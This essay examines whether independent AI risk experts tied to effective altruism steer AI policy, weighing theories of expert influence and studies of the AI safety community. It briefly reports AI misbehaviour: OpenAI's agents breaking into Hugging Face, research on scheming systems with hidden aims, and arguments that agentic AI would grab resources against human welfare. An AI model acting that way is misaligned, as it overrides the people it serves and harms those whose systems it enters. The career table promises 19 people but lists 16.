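# Independent AI risk experts and their influence on policy

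## The experts and the claim about their power

Independent AI risk experts study the dangers of artificial intelligence and work neither for a government nor for a company that trains the most capable AI models. They include university professors, staff of nonprofit research groups and think tanks, and former employees of the AI companies. Some fear that advanced AI could end human civilisation, some study discrimination and surveillance by systems already in use, and some think the warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. In recent years they have testified to legislatures, tested new models, written reports for governments and privately advised officials. Critics in politics, business and journalism say that AI policy is driven by a small, informal group of these experts with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Members of the movement and their defenders deny this.

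An *independent expert* is someone with recognised knowledge of AI risk who works for neither a government nor a *frontier developer*, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models. Employment is a crude test of independence, but anyone can check it. By this test, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is an insider, even though he has called for slower AI development in terms that many outside experts share. A *commentator* writes or speaks regularly on AI risk for the public without doing original research on it.

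"Recognised" is the harder word to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that where people draw the boundaries of a field affects which researchers the public and politicians treat as experts. Anyone who counts experts therefore needs a *boundary rule*, a stated rule for who belongs to the group, and the choice of rule can determine the result in advance.

### Hard cases

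Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. He is still a professor, so he is an independent expert. But governments provided the report's mandate and secretariat, so an official who follows its advice is using a process the state set up rather than listening to a private group.

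Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now forecasts AI development at a nonprofit. The employment rule has counted him as independent since he left, because it covers only current employers. Former employees have seen things that outsiders cannot, but they may also have friends at the company, shares in it or a grievance against it, and the rule does not account for these.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, is harder to classify. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free tokens (the units in which developers meter model use), and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, and four of them took part in the Frontier Risk Report,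 which METR lists among its achievements in *Why donate?*. Its founder, Barnes, says METR must also compete with the developers for staff, because it needs people who understand how the newest models are trained. METR passes the employment test and most of the financial tests, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, which gives developers leverage that donation rules can't remove.

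Philanthropic funding raises a similar difficulty, because donors' wealth may come from AI companies. When OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan concludes that scrutiny of the developers is coming to depend on the developers' own valuations.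 The worry about incentives is fair, but Berger's figure is a projection for philanthropy as a whole, and the newly rich may not spend the money on AI safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long AI newsletter that many people in the field read. He is a commentator, however well informed, because he gathers and judges other people's findings. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he covers a Senate hearing on rogue AI by relaying another viewer's notes, explaining that he didn't have time to watch the two-and-a-half-hour video.

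Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues that current language models are unreliable and far from human-level intelligence, and he wants governments to regulate them. His research record makes him an independent expert, although much of his work is now commentary. Leaving him off a list of AI risk experts because he doubts the technology would make the experts seem to agree more than they do.

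### Existential risk and the people who study it

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out the usual argument that AI poses such a risk. In this argument, systems will become more agentic as they become more capable, meaning better able to pursue distant goals through a series of actions without supervision. Their goals are then likely to clash with human welfare, because more resources help with almost any goal and humans need those resources too. Proponents cite experiments in reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which systems learned goals that their designers had not intended. Many sceptics accept these results but do not think they show that a machine would overpower its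 makers.

*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is right to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which rates charities by their results. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income. Concern for AI came later. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, explains that some members came to regard the loss of all future generations as a disaster that would outweigh any short-term concern, a view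 known as longtermism. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. The movement has no leader, but it has rich donors, who once included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. It also has ties to Anthropic, where Karnofsky works and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

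The *rationalist community* began online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its members try to reason explicitly from evidence and probabilities. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily in membership and ideas, but their starting points differ, and a person can donate to malaria charities for decades without ever reading Yudkowsky. Many newcomers find the community through his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which is more than 600,000 words long. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes the novel as a recruiting tool and criticizes both movements from the left for deferring to a supposed elite.

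*AI ethics researchers* study mainly present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) cites a typical finding that an algorithm used at hospitals across the United States assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients. Evidence of this kind comes from systems in use and the people they have hurt. Researchers who study catastrophic risks reason about systems that do not yet exist, or look for early signs of danger in those that do. In 2023 TIME also described a difference in attitude, with ethics researchers sceptical of AI's power and the companies' motives, and catastrophe researchers convinced of AI's importance and the companies' good faith. The second half of that description no longer fits well. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 for fear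 of catastrophe, accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

Some people work across the divide. Jess Whittlestone, the subject of TIME's profile, was then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She concentrated on extreme risks, but she urged British officials to consult AI ethics experts and worried that attention to extreme risks had almost gone too far. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to drop the divide altogether. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. A study of biased software therefore qualifies as fully as a study of machines that escape control, and they think political discussions of AI safety should include researchers of both kinds. Under that definition, the group of "AI safety experts" would be much larger and more divided than under the narrow one.

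### Who makes the claim, and who denies it

The *small-circle claim* is that a small informal group of independent experts drives AI policy. David Sacks, at the time President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks drew on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who traces more than $1 billion to a few donors and considers the result a top-down movement. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* had brought a version of the claim to a wide audience in 2023. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) places members of the movement in key posts in the American and British governments. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking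 Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attributes the publicity around Coxon's resignation to an organised network. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes the boldest version of the claim, alleging a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit and attended an EA conference in New York, disputed in Khaleej Times that EA is a monolith. Singer thinks the Trump administration, which was circulating a memo against EA by September 2026, has misunderstood the movement's purpose.

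### Four parts of the claim

The two sides often talk past each other because the claim has four parts, and each can fail while the others stand.

1. **The group is small and closely tied.** Weiss-Blatt's own map contains hundreds of organisations and a handful of large donors. It shows a small group if the boundary rule admits only funders and a large one if it admits everyone they fund.
2. **Its members share beliefs.** A common donor does not guarantee a common opinion. Some organisations near EA want a pause in AI development, while Open Philanthropy paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the very companies that a pause would stop.
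3. **They reach officials through informal channels.** Friendships, private dinners and unrecorded calls are informal; a public hearing or a published book is not. Representative Greg Casar, according to Mowshowitz, came to take existential risk seriously by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares and which any voter can buy.
4. **Policy would have been different without them.** This part carries the accusation, and it is the hardest to prove, since nobody can observe the world in which the experts stayed silent.

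Accusers tend to prove that the experts are connected but merely assert that they control policy. The Stanford Review lists forum accounts, old jobs, shared homes and common funders, then a sequence of events in the summer of 2026: the Hugging Face breach, a bill in Congress, an open letter, METR and Redwood's investigation, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The ties, if all accurate, show that the people involved know one another well, but not that anyone planned the sequence or that Congress would otherwise have ignored the breach. Defenders are also mistaken when they cite the movement's internal disagreements to answer the charge of power, because a large and divided field can still change policy.

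*Access* means being heard by officials. *Influence* means changing a policy from what it would have been without the person or group. Suppose a researcher meets a minister five times in the spring, and in June the minister announces that AI companies must report serious accidents within 15 days. The minister's diary proves access. If the ministry's draft from the previous autumn already contained the rule and the 15-day deadline, the researcher influenced neither. If the draft allowed 60 days, and the minister shortened the period after their third meeting for a reason that appears only in the researcher's work, the researcher probably influenced the deadline, though not the decision to have a rule.

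Most of the public evidence of the experts' influence concerns their access to lawmakers. Soares used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but Mowshowitz describes a Washington meeting planned with one representative at which about six came through with urgent questions. Kokotajlo and METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the Senate hearing on rogue AI. Both occasions followed the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation, so lawmakers may have invited the experts because of those events rather than because the experts were persuasive.

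### Rival explanations

Evidence for influence has to rule out four other causes of policy: company lobbying, shocking events, public opinion and officials' own aims.

Company lobbying can push in either direction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sacks all spoke with Trump in May 2026, around the time he postponed an order on AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic, by contrast, favours stronger rules, and The Stanford Review places it among the top sources of campaign money for Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the two congressmen who introduced AI bills just after the breach became public. The newspaper uses these donations in its case against EA, but they fit just as well with ordinary corporate lobbying.

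Shocking events can move officials who have ignored experts for years. Trump began his second term by freeing AI from government constraints, yet fifteen months later the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this change to models that find security flaws very quickly, above all Anthropic's Mythos. Lieu's press release for his bill cited the Hugging Face breach. The influence of events is hard to separate entirely from that of experts, because somebody has to explain to legislators what a breach means.

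Public opinion gives politicians their own reason to act. Mowshowitz reports a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and another in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The issue was not yet pressing for voters, though. The pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to them. Sacks would object that experts and their funders manufactured this opinion, and he points to surveys in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans expected AI's benefits to outweigh its harms. If he is right, public opinion is one way the experts influence policy, rather than a separate influence on politicians. But the gap between the two countries cannot establish that by itself, since they differ in many ways besides EA grants. Adelstein also observes that most people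 worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors talk about.

Officials also have aims before any expert visits them, and they can choose advisers who already agree with them. Smith attributes the Trump administration's policy framework of March 2026 to a belief in markets and in the inevitability of AI progress. The framework omits algorithmic bias and most questions of data privacy, though researchers have published a great deal on these subjects. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* reports that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried enough about weak safeguards to meet other officials almost daily for months. The same article describes how Sacks talked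 Trump out of the May order in a last-minute phone call while keeping financial ties to a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI. His intervention could count as an official's own aim or as industry lobbying, and a study that counts it as only one will misjudge the other.

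## Theories of expert influence and fieldwork on AI safety

Political scientists were studying how experts influence governments long before AI risk became a public issue. They disagree about what gives an expert influence, and therefore about what evidence an investigator should look for. Scholars have recently begun to study the AI safety community itself, reading its forums and papers to learn how it attracts people and shapes their beliefs.

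### Haas's epistemic communities

The best-known theory comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* defines an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

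1. values, which give them a reason to act together;
2. beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would help;
3. standards for judging what counts as knowledge;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it.

The economics profession as a whole is not an epistemic community because its members share methods but not aims, although a group of Keynesians pressing for particular policies could be one. An interest group has common aims but doesn't need an agreed body of knowledge. Haas expects an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if evidence contradicts its causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on.

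In Haas's account, experts gain influence when officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock. The officials cannot tell which policy would serve their own interests, so they turn to specialists, who explain the causes and rule out some of the options. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, and their view of the problem outlasts the crisis. Haas allows that officials may instead want backing for a decision they have already made, or someone to share the blame if it goes wrong. He also draws a limit on expert influence from John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only on matters removed from the political fight.

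AI risk experts as a whole do not meet this definition. The wide account of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour would group together people who differ in their values and in their views of what causes harm. Experts who fear catastrophe come closer to meeting it. They share an argument about why capable systems would clash with human welfare, and many share the values of effective altruism. It is less clear that they share a policy enterprise, because some want to halt the development of advanced AI and others want to make the next models safer. Haas's test of withdrawal is also hard to apply, because evidence against a forecast about systems that do not yet exist may not appear for years.

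### Belfield's five conditions, then and now

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied the theory of epistemic communities to AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses five conditions for success from *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), in which the political scientist Mai'a Cross condensed earlier research on when experts persuade governments. Belfield thought all five favoured the AI community, though some of these advantages might not last.

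| Condition | Belfield's verdict in 2020 | What he expected next |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Met: AI's effects were complex, new and recently prominent | A weaker sense of crisis, but lasting complexity |
| Experts can reach decision-makers and understand them | Met: campaigners had anticipated national positions in talks on autonomous weapons | Continued access at a high level |
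| The field has respected data, a technical subject and aims that fit existing institutions | Largely met: there were figures on biased and faulty software, but not on the human cost of autonomous weapons | Better data |
| Experts act early, or in a technocratic phase | Met: activism in 2015 helped set the terms of debate on safe and ethical AI | Terms that harden, and a more political debate |
| Their coalition is credible and more cohesive than its rivals | Met in some respects | Uncertain, above all on military work |

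He concluded that the window of influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to close. His evidence included a European Union group of 52 experts. The responsible commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, had strongly hinted that the group's work would inform regulation. He also recorded the failure of an open letter on autonomous weapons, which some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed but which had not yet led to an international ban.

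Two features of Belfield's study limit how far its findings apply to independent experts. His AI community included engineers and researchers inside companies, and he explained part of its success by their bargaining power. When Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after about 3,000 employees had protested, it had reason to fear losing staff it could not easily replace. Professors and think tanks cannot threaten a company with that loss. Belfield also changed one of the conditions for expert influence in Cross's table, which states that experts do better on issues involving natural systems, such as the environment, than on those involving social systems. Belfield wrote "technical systems" instead, which makes AI a more favorable case for expert influence than it would be under Cross's wording.

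Six years later, the first condition holds more firmly than he expected. The Hugging Face breach has heightened the sense of crisis, even though AI still ranks low among voters' concerns. But uncertainty helps experts only when officials feel it, and a president who calls the warnings a hoax has little reason to ask anyone to explain them.

Experts' access has improved more in Congress, where they have testified and briefed members, than in the Trump administration, which produced a memo against effective altruism. The standard in Cross's table is access to all the necessary top decision-makers, so access to many friendly legislators is not enough.

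The third condition is only partly met. Outside testers such as METR now produce evidence about dangerous capabilities, so experts have more to show officials than they did in 2020. But the fit with existing institutions is poor in Washington. The administration's framework left out algorithmic bias even though AI ethics researchers had measured it in systems in daily use, so good data is evidently not enough when the government rejects the experts' aims.

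Belfield's forecast for the fourth condition has largely come true. Members of Congress are drafting bills, and the president's aides have quarrelled over an executive order, so the debate is no longer technocratic. Anthony Zito's research on European acid rain policy, which Cross summarises, found that experts have the most influence early on, when the costs of change are unknown and a crisis has unsettled officials. As Belfield predicted, new AI capabilities can recreate that early phase by raising questions on which no ministry has a settled position.

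Cohesion is the weakest of the five conditions, and it depends on which side is more united. Experts disagree about a pause and about the priority of present harms, but their opponents are divided too, since Anthropic wants stronger rules while other companies resist them. Credibility may matter more. Haas (2001), in *Policy Knowledge*, calls a reputation for impartial expertise the major source of an expert community's power. Sacks and other critics attack that reputation by describing the experts as a network paid by EA donors, which can weaken the experts even where it is unfair.

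### Colleges, coalitions and windows

The sociologist Diana Crane studied *invisible colleges*, informal networks of leading researchers from different organisations who exchange ideas. In work on international scientific associations, quoted by Haas, she found that political influence often lay with a committee of experts rather than with the association itself, and that an invisible college helped connect different bodies' scattered programmes. Her theory predicts that ideas will travel through personal contacts and that the same few people will turn up in several institutions. Co-authorship records can partly reveal this pattern. Of the theories here, hers comes closest to the small-circle claim, but an invisible college can form simply because researchers value one another's work, without any plan to control policy.

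The political scientist Paul Sabatier thought that experts usually act as part of *advocacy coalitions* rather than as a separate force. In these coalitions, officials, researchers, journalists and interest groups who share basic beliefs work together for a decade or more against a rival coalition. Members may change their minds about details when new evidence appears, but they seldom give up their core beliefs, so major change usually requires a shock or a shift in political power. On this theory, Sacks also belongs to a coalition, along with the investors who oppose regulation and the researchers who think fears about AI are overblown. Some of Haas's critics hold a similar view. According to Cross, James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop object that experts inevitably become political activists and end up bargaining like everyone else instead of persuading by their knowledge.

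In John Kingdon's account of American politics, problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and specialists may keep a proposal ready for years without persuading policymakers to adopt it. An accident or an election then brings the three together and opens a *policy window*, which soon closes. The theory predicts that governments will suddenly adopt ideas they have long ignored. An expert may determine the contents of a law that would not have passed without the event.

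Suppose a computer scientist meets a minister in March, and in June parliament passes a law on testing AI models. Each theory explains the meeting differently and points an investigator to different records.

| Theory | Why the two met | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Haas: epistemic community | The minister did not understand the problem and needed an explanation | After March the minister gives a new account of the causes, and officials drop options that the expert had ruled out |
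| Crane: invisible college | A colleague of the expert's made the introduction | The same idea reached the ministry separately through several of the expert's close contacts |
| Sabatier: advocacy coalition | They were already allies | Both had held their positions for years, and the minister uses the expert's work against opponents |
| Kingdon: policy window | A recent accident sent the minister looking for a ready proposal | The proposal is older than the accident, and the ministry had ignored it before |

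All four theories predict the meeting, so an entry in the minister's diary is not evidence for one over another. They differ most on whether the expert had influence. If Sabatier's explanation is right, the minister may have invited an ally to confirm a decision already made, and the law would have passed without the expert. If Haas's is right, the expert changed how the minister understood the problem, which could affect later laws too. More than one explanation can also apply, for instance when an accident opens a policy window and the minister turns to an old ally for a proposal.

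Haas complained that much of the earlier research on policy networks described small groups of specialists without showing how much they affected policy. Demortain (2017) raises a similar doubt about Haas's own concept, the epistemic community. He concludes that it is more a label for loose sets of experts who circulate knowledge and successfully claim to own it than a cohesive group that causes policy change. If he is right, AI safety experts might get the credit or blame for a rule that lawyers and civil servants did as much to shape.

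### How the AI safety community sustains itself

In a 2024 study in *First Monday*, the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors sought to explain how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. According to a summary from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". They draw on material from four areas in which the community recruits people or produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

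They use Haas's term "epistemic community" more loosely than he did. Their definition requires members to share clearly defined values and methods of producing knowledge, but not a common policy enterprise. A group could therefore qualify without agreeing on a single law, and the label alone does not show how much power the group has over governments.

The study opens with an imagined student who wants to work on the ethics of computing. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and follows debates on web forums. She decides that she should work on AI risk, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers posted on the same forums in her spare time. The forums that helped persuade her are now also where she finds the research she uses to judge whether she was right. One of these forums, the AI Alignment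 Forum, has a formal barrier to entry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains that authors join by earning the trust of existing members, and that working professionally on alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, is not enough.

Researchers' forecasts also affect how they check their work. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. If researchers don't submit their findings to journals, reviewers can't criticize them, and this may shield the forecasts from outside criticism as well.

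Prizes let donors decide which questions deserve effort. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI. The fund belonged to the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead wrote that payment was very unlikely and pointed entrants to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. The episode supports Ahmed's argument only in part, because although two donors with related interests set the question, the first offered a large sum to anyone who could show that its assumptions were wrong, which a group intent only on repeating its views would be unlikely to do.

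Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that these activities reinforce one another and fuse the community's moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. Their claims about outside influence go further than their evidence supports. They say that the spread of members through technology companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI", and that talk of existential risk has led policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic to turn to the community for solutions. Such input is access rather than influence, and the study's four sites are places where community members talk mainly to each other.

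The study also largely leaves out other communities, including AI ethics researchers. That limit is reasonable for a detailed description, but it makes the findings hard to interpret. Economists and physicists also have career advice, favourite journals and prizes, and tend to train people who think like them. Without a comparison, readers cannot tell whether the AI safety community is unusually closed or just a young discipline with rich donors.

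Ahmed, who came to the subject through her work on the supposed AI race between the United States and China, goes further in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. She describes philanthropists who pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, some of whom arrive sharing the AI safety community's assumptions, and she worries that readers will mistake a niche view for the consensus. She also estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety. She does not explain how she decided who counts, and her estimate means that about four fifths of the people listed come from elsewhere. According to the same page, Ahmed herself has worked with the European Commission and the US State Department, so critics of the AI safety community also have access to officials.

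In his commentary *Contesting AI Safety*, Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024) turns a description of a community into a claim about its power when he credits Ahmed's team with describing a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking". Yet his own comparison of official texts suggests that the meaning of safety is contested. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as protection from unintended harms, including discrimination, while California's 2024 bill SB 1047 concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial losses, so an AI model could satisfy one and fail the other. Wang calls safety a *boundary object*, an idea loose enough that groups can cooperate over it without agreeing on what it means. If he is right, politicians may adopt the word "safety" without adopting the beliefs of the people who made it popular.

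### The argument over insularity

People near the centre of the community also criticise its closeness. An article in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, argues that a small, homogeneous group, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, is doing much of society's preparation for advanced AI without enough scrutiny. Researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and partners. Transformer's sources say they generally handle the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith. The larger risk, according to the article, is that a few ideas come to dominate because members of the group keep hearing them from each other.

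Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. Academic specialists in language processing complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with the field's usual conferences. The article also cites critics of research on "scheming", in which AI systems pursue hidden aims. They warn that the papers come mostly from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that such systems were near, and compare them to the ape language researchers of fifty years ago, who saw what they hoped to see. Hendrycks's own position complicates the charge, because he leads one of the field's best-known organisations and openly rejects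 one of its most popular research programmes.

Researchers inside the community defend their habits mostly by citing speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the pace of AI development. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Peer review in computer science also works badly, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT, and machine learning researchers of every kind now publish before review. These are good reasons to avoid journals, but they don't explain the other answers that David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, collected from AI safety researchers outside universities, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

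A better defence is that most academics dismissed the field as fringe until recently, so its researchers had to find money and readers outside universities. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Academics have since become more accepting. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, which should bring in people with other backgrounds, although the programme depends on the same circle of donors.

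Members also criticise one another in public. On the Effective Altruism Forum, JWS worries in *JWS's Shortform* that AI safety has a "legitimacy problem" and endorses a call by the researcher Richard Ngo to concentrate on legitimacy and competence. JWS also praises a replication posted on the forum, in which people involved in the original work helped to trace where the models differed and which disagreements were really moral. On LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* mocks the reasoning that a person who recruits two others has doubled their impact, because nobody would do the research if everyone followed it. These exchanges suggest that the community can listen to criticism, but they don't answer the complaint about outsiders, since they all took place on the community's own sites.

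*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limits or remaining risks in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a study of at least thirty, and with so few cases the true share of verified papers could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh, because replications normally appear after the paper they test. The pilot included no papers from mainstream AI research, where Navaie says independent verification is also limited, so it cannot show that alignment researchers check one another's work less than other AI researchers do.

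Insularity could either strengthen or weaken the community's political influence. Cross expects a cohesive group to be more persuasive, because officials tend to trust advice when every expert gives it, and she thinks strong social bonds can help members overcome substantive disagreements. Living and working together might therefore make AI safety experts more effective at influencing a ministry even while it makes their research less reliable. But they could lose influence once the public learns about the shared houses and common donors, because that would damage the reputation for impartiality that Haas describes. The first effect probably dominates while an issue is obscure, and the second once journalists start mapping the connections between the people involved.

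### From a community to a policy

A study of forums can show that a group has common beliefs, teaches them to newcomers and rewards those who develop them. Interviews can test how deep the agreement goes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for example, asked its participants a standard list of questions, starting with whether human-level AI will come and what form it is likely to take. It was more qualitative than earlier surveys because it sought ideas too vague or intuitive for a questionnaire. But such work observes the experts, not the officials among whom policy changes. A researcher studying a forum can see that a member has joined a ministry, but not what the ministry had drafted before then, or whether it hired the member for already agreeing with the minister.

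In Haas's procedure for studying influence, the investigator first identifies the members and their beliefs, using early publications, testimony, speeches and interviews. The next steps are to follow the members' activities, show that they affected decision-makers at particular moments, identify realistic outcomes that their influence ruled out, and test other explanations. Ahmed and her co-authors supply much of the first step, but a study of influence also needs the others. For those, Cross recommends case studies, interviews and *process tracing*, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence expected under each rival explanation, such as changes between drafts of a law.

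Haas also wants to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. If two governments adopted the same testing rule after the same accident, and only one had AI safety experts among its advisers, the experts would seem to have made little difference. But this comparison can mislead because governments copy one another. Haas expected experts' ideas to spread from the officials they had persuaded to officials abroad, so the experts might have influenced the second government's rule without advising it.

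## Careers, institutions and numbers

Investigators can study how many AI risk experts there are and where they come from through *collective biography*, or prosopography, a method used by historians. They set a rule for whom to include, record the same facts about each person, and look for patterns that a single life would not reveal. Lawrence Stone, who explained the method in a 1971 article, valued it for uncovering the interests and connections beneath political rhetoric, and critics of AI safety have a similar aim. However, gaps in the records bias the results. Roman writers wrote mainly about the ruling elite, so historians must use inscriptions and papyri to study everyone else. A list of AI experts drawn from books and the press will likewise favour famous people.

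### Nineteen careers

The 19 people in the table work outside governments and frontier developers, are prominent in the English-language debate about AI risk, and have publicly documented careers. The selection reserves places for AI ethics researchers and for sceptics who think warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. People in this field change jobs often, so the table shows the year to which each post applies.

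| Person | Camp | Training | Earlier work | Post and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Catastrophe | PhD, computer science, McGill | Bell Labs | Professor, Université de Montréal (2026) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Catastrophe | PhD, artificial intelligence, Edinburgh | Carnegie Mellon; Google until 2023 | Professor emeritus, University of Toronto (2025) |
| Stuart Russell | Catastrophe | PhD, computer science, Stanford | Berkeley since 1986 | Professor, University of California, Berkeley (2025) |
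| Max Tegmark | Catastrophe | PhD, physics, Berkeley | University of Pennsylvania | Professor, MIT; president, Future of Life Institute (2025) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Catastrophe | Self-taught | His own institute | Founder, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) |
| Nate Soares | Catastrophe | Bachelor's degree, George Washington University | Google | President, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) |
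| Daniel Kokotajlo | Catastrophe | Doctoral study in philosophy, North Carolina | OpenAI until 2024 | AI Futures Project (2026) |
| Beth Barnes | Catastrophe | Bachelor's degree, computer science, Cambridge | DeepMind; OpenAI; Alignment Research Center | Founder, METR (2025) |
| Dan Hendrycks | Catastrophe | PhD, computer science, Berkeley | University research | Director, Center for AI Safety (2025) |
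| Jess Whittlestone | Catastrophe | PhD, behavioural science | Two research centres at Cambridge | Head of AI policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2023) |
| Richard Ngo | Catastrophe | Master's degree, Cambridge | DeepMind; OpenAI | Independent researcher (2026) |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Catastrophe | Bachelor's degree, mathematics, Columbia | Professional card player; trader | Newsletter author (2026) |
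| Timnit Gebru | Present harms | PhD, electrical engineering, Stanford | Microsoft; Google until 2020 | Founder, Distributed AI Research Institute (2025) |
| Joy Buolamwini | Present harms | PhD, media arts and sciences, MIT | MIT Media Lab | Founder, Algorithmic Justice League (2025) |
| Emily Bender | Present harms | PhD, linguistics, Stanford | University research | Professor, University of Washington (2025) |
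| Arvind Narayanan | Sceptic | PhD, computer science, Texas | Stanford | Professor, Princeton (2023) |
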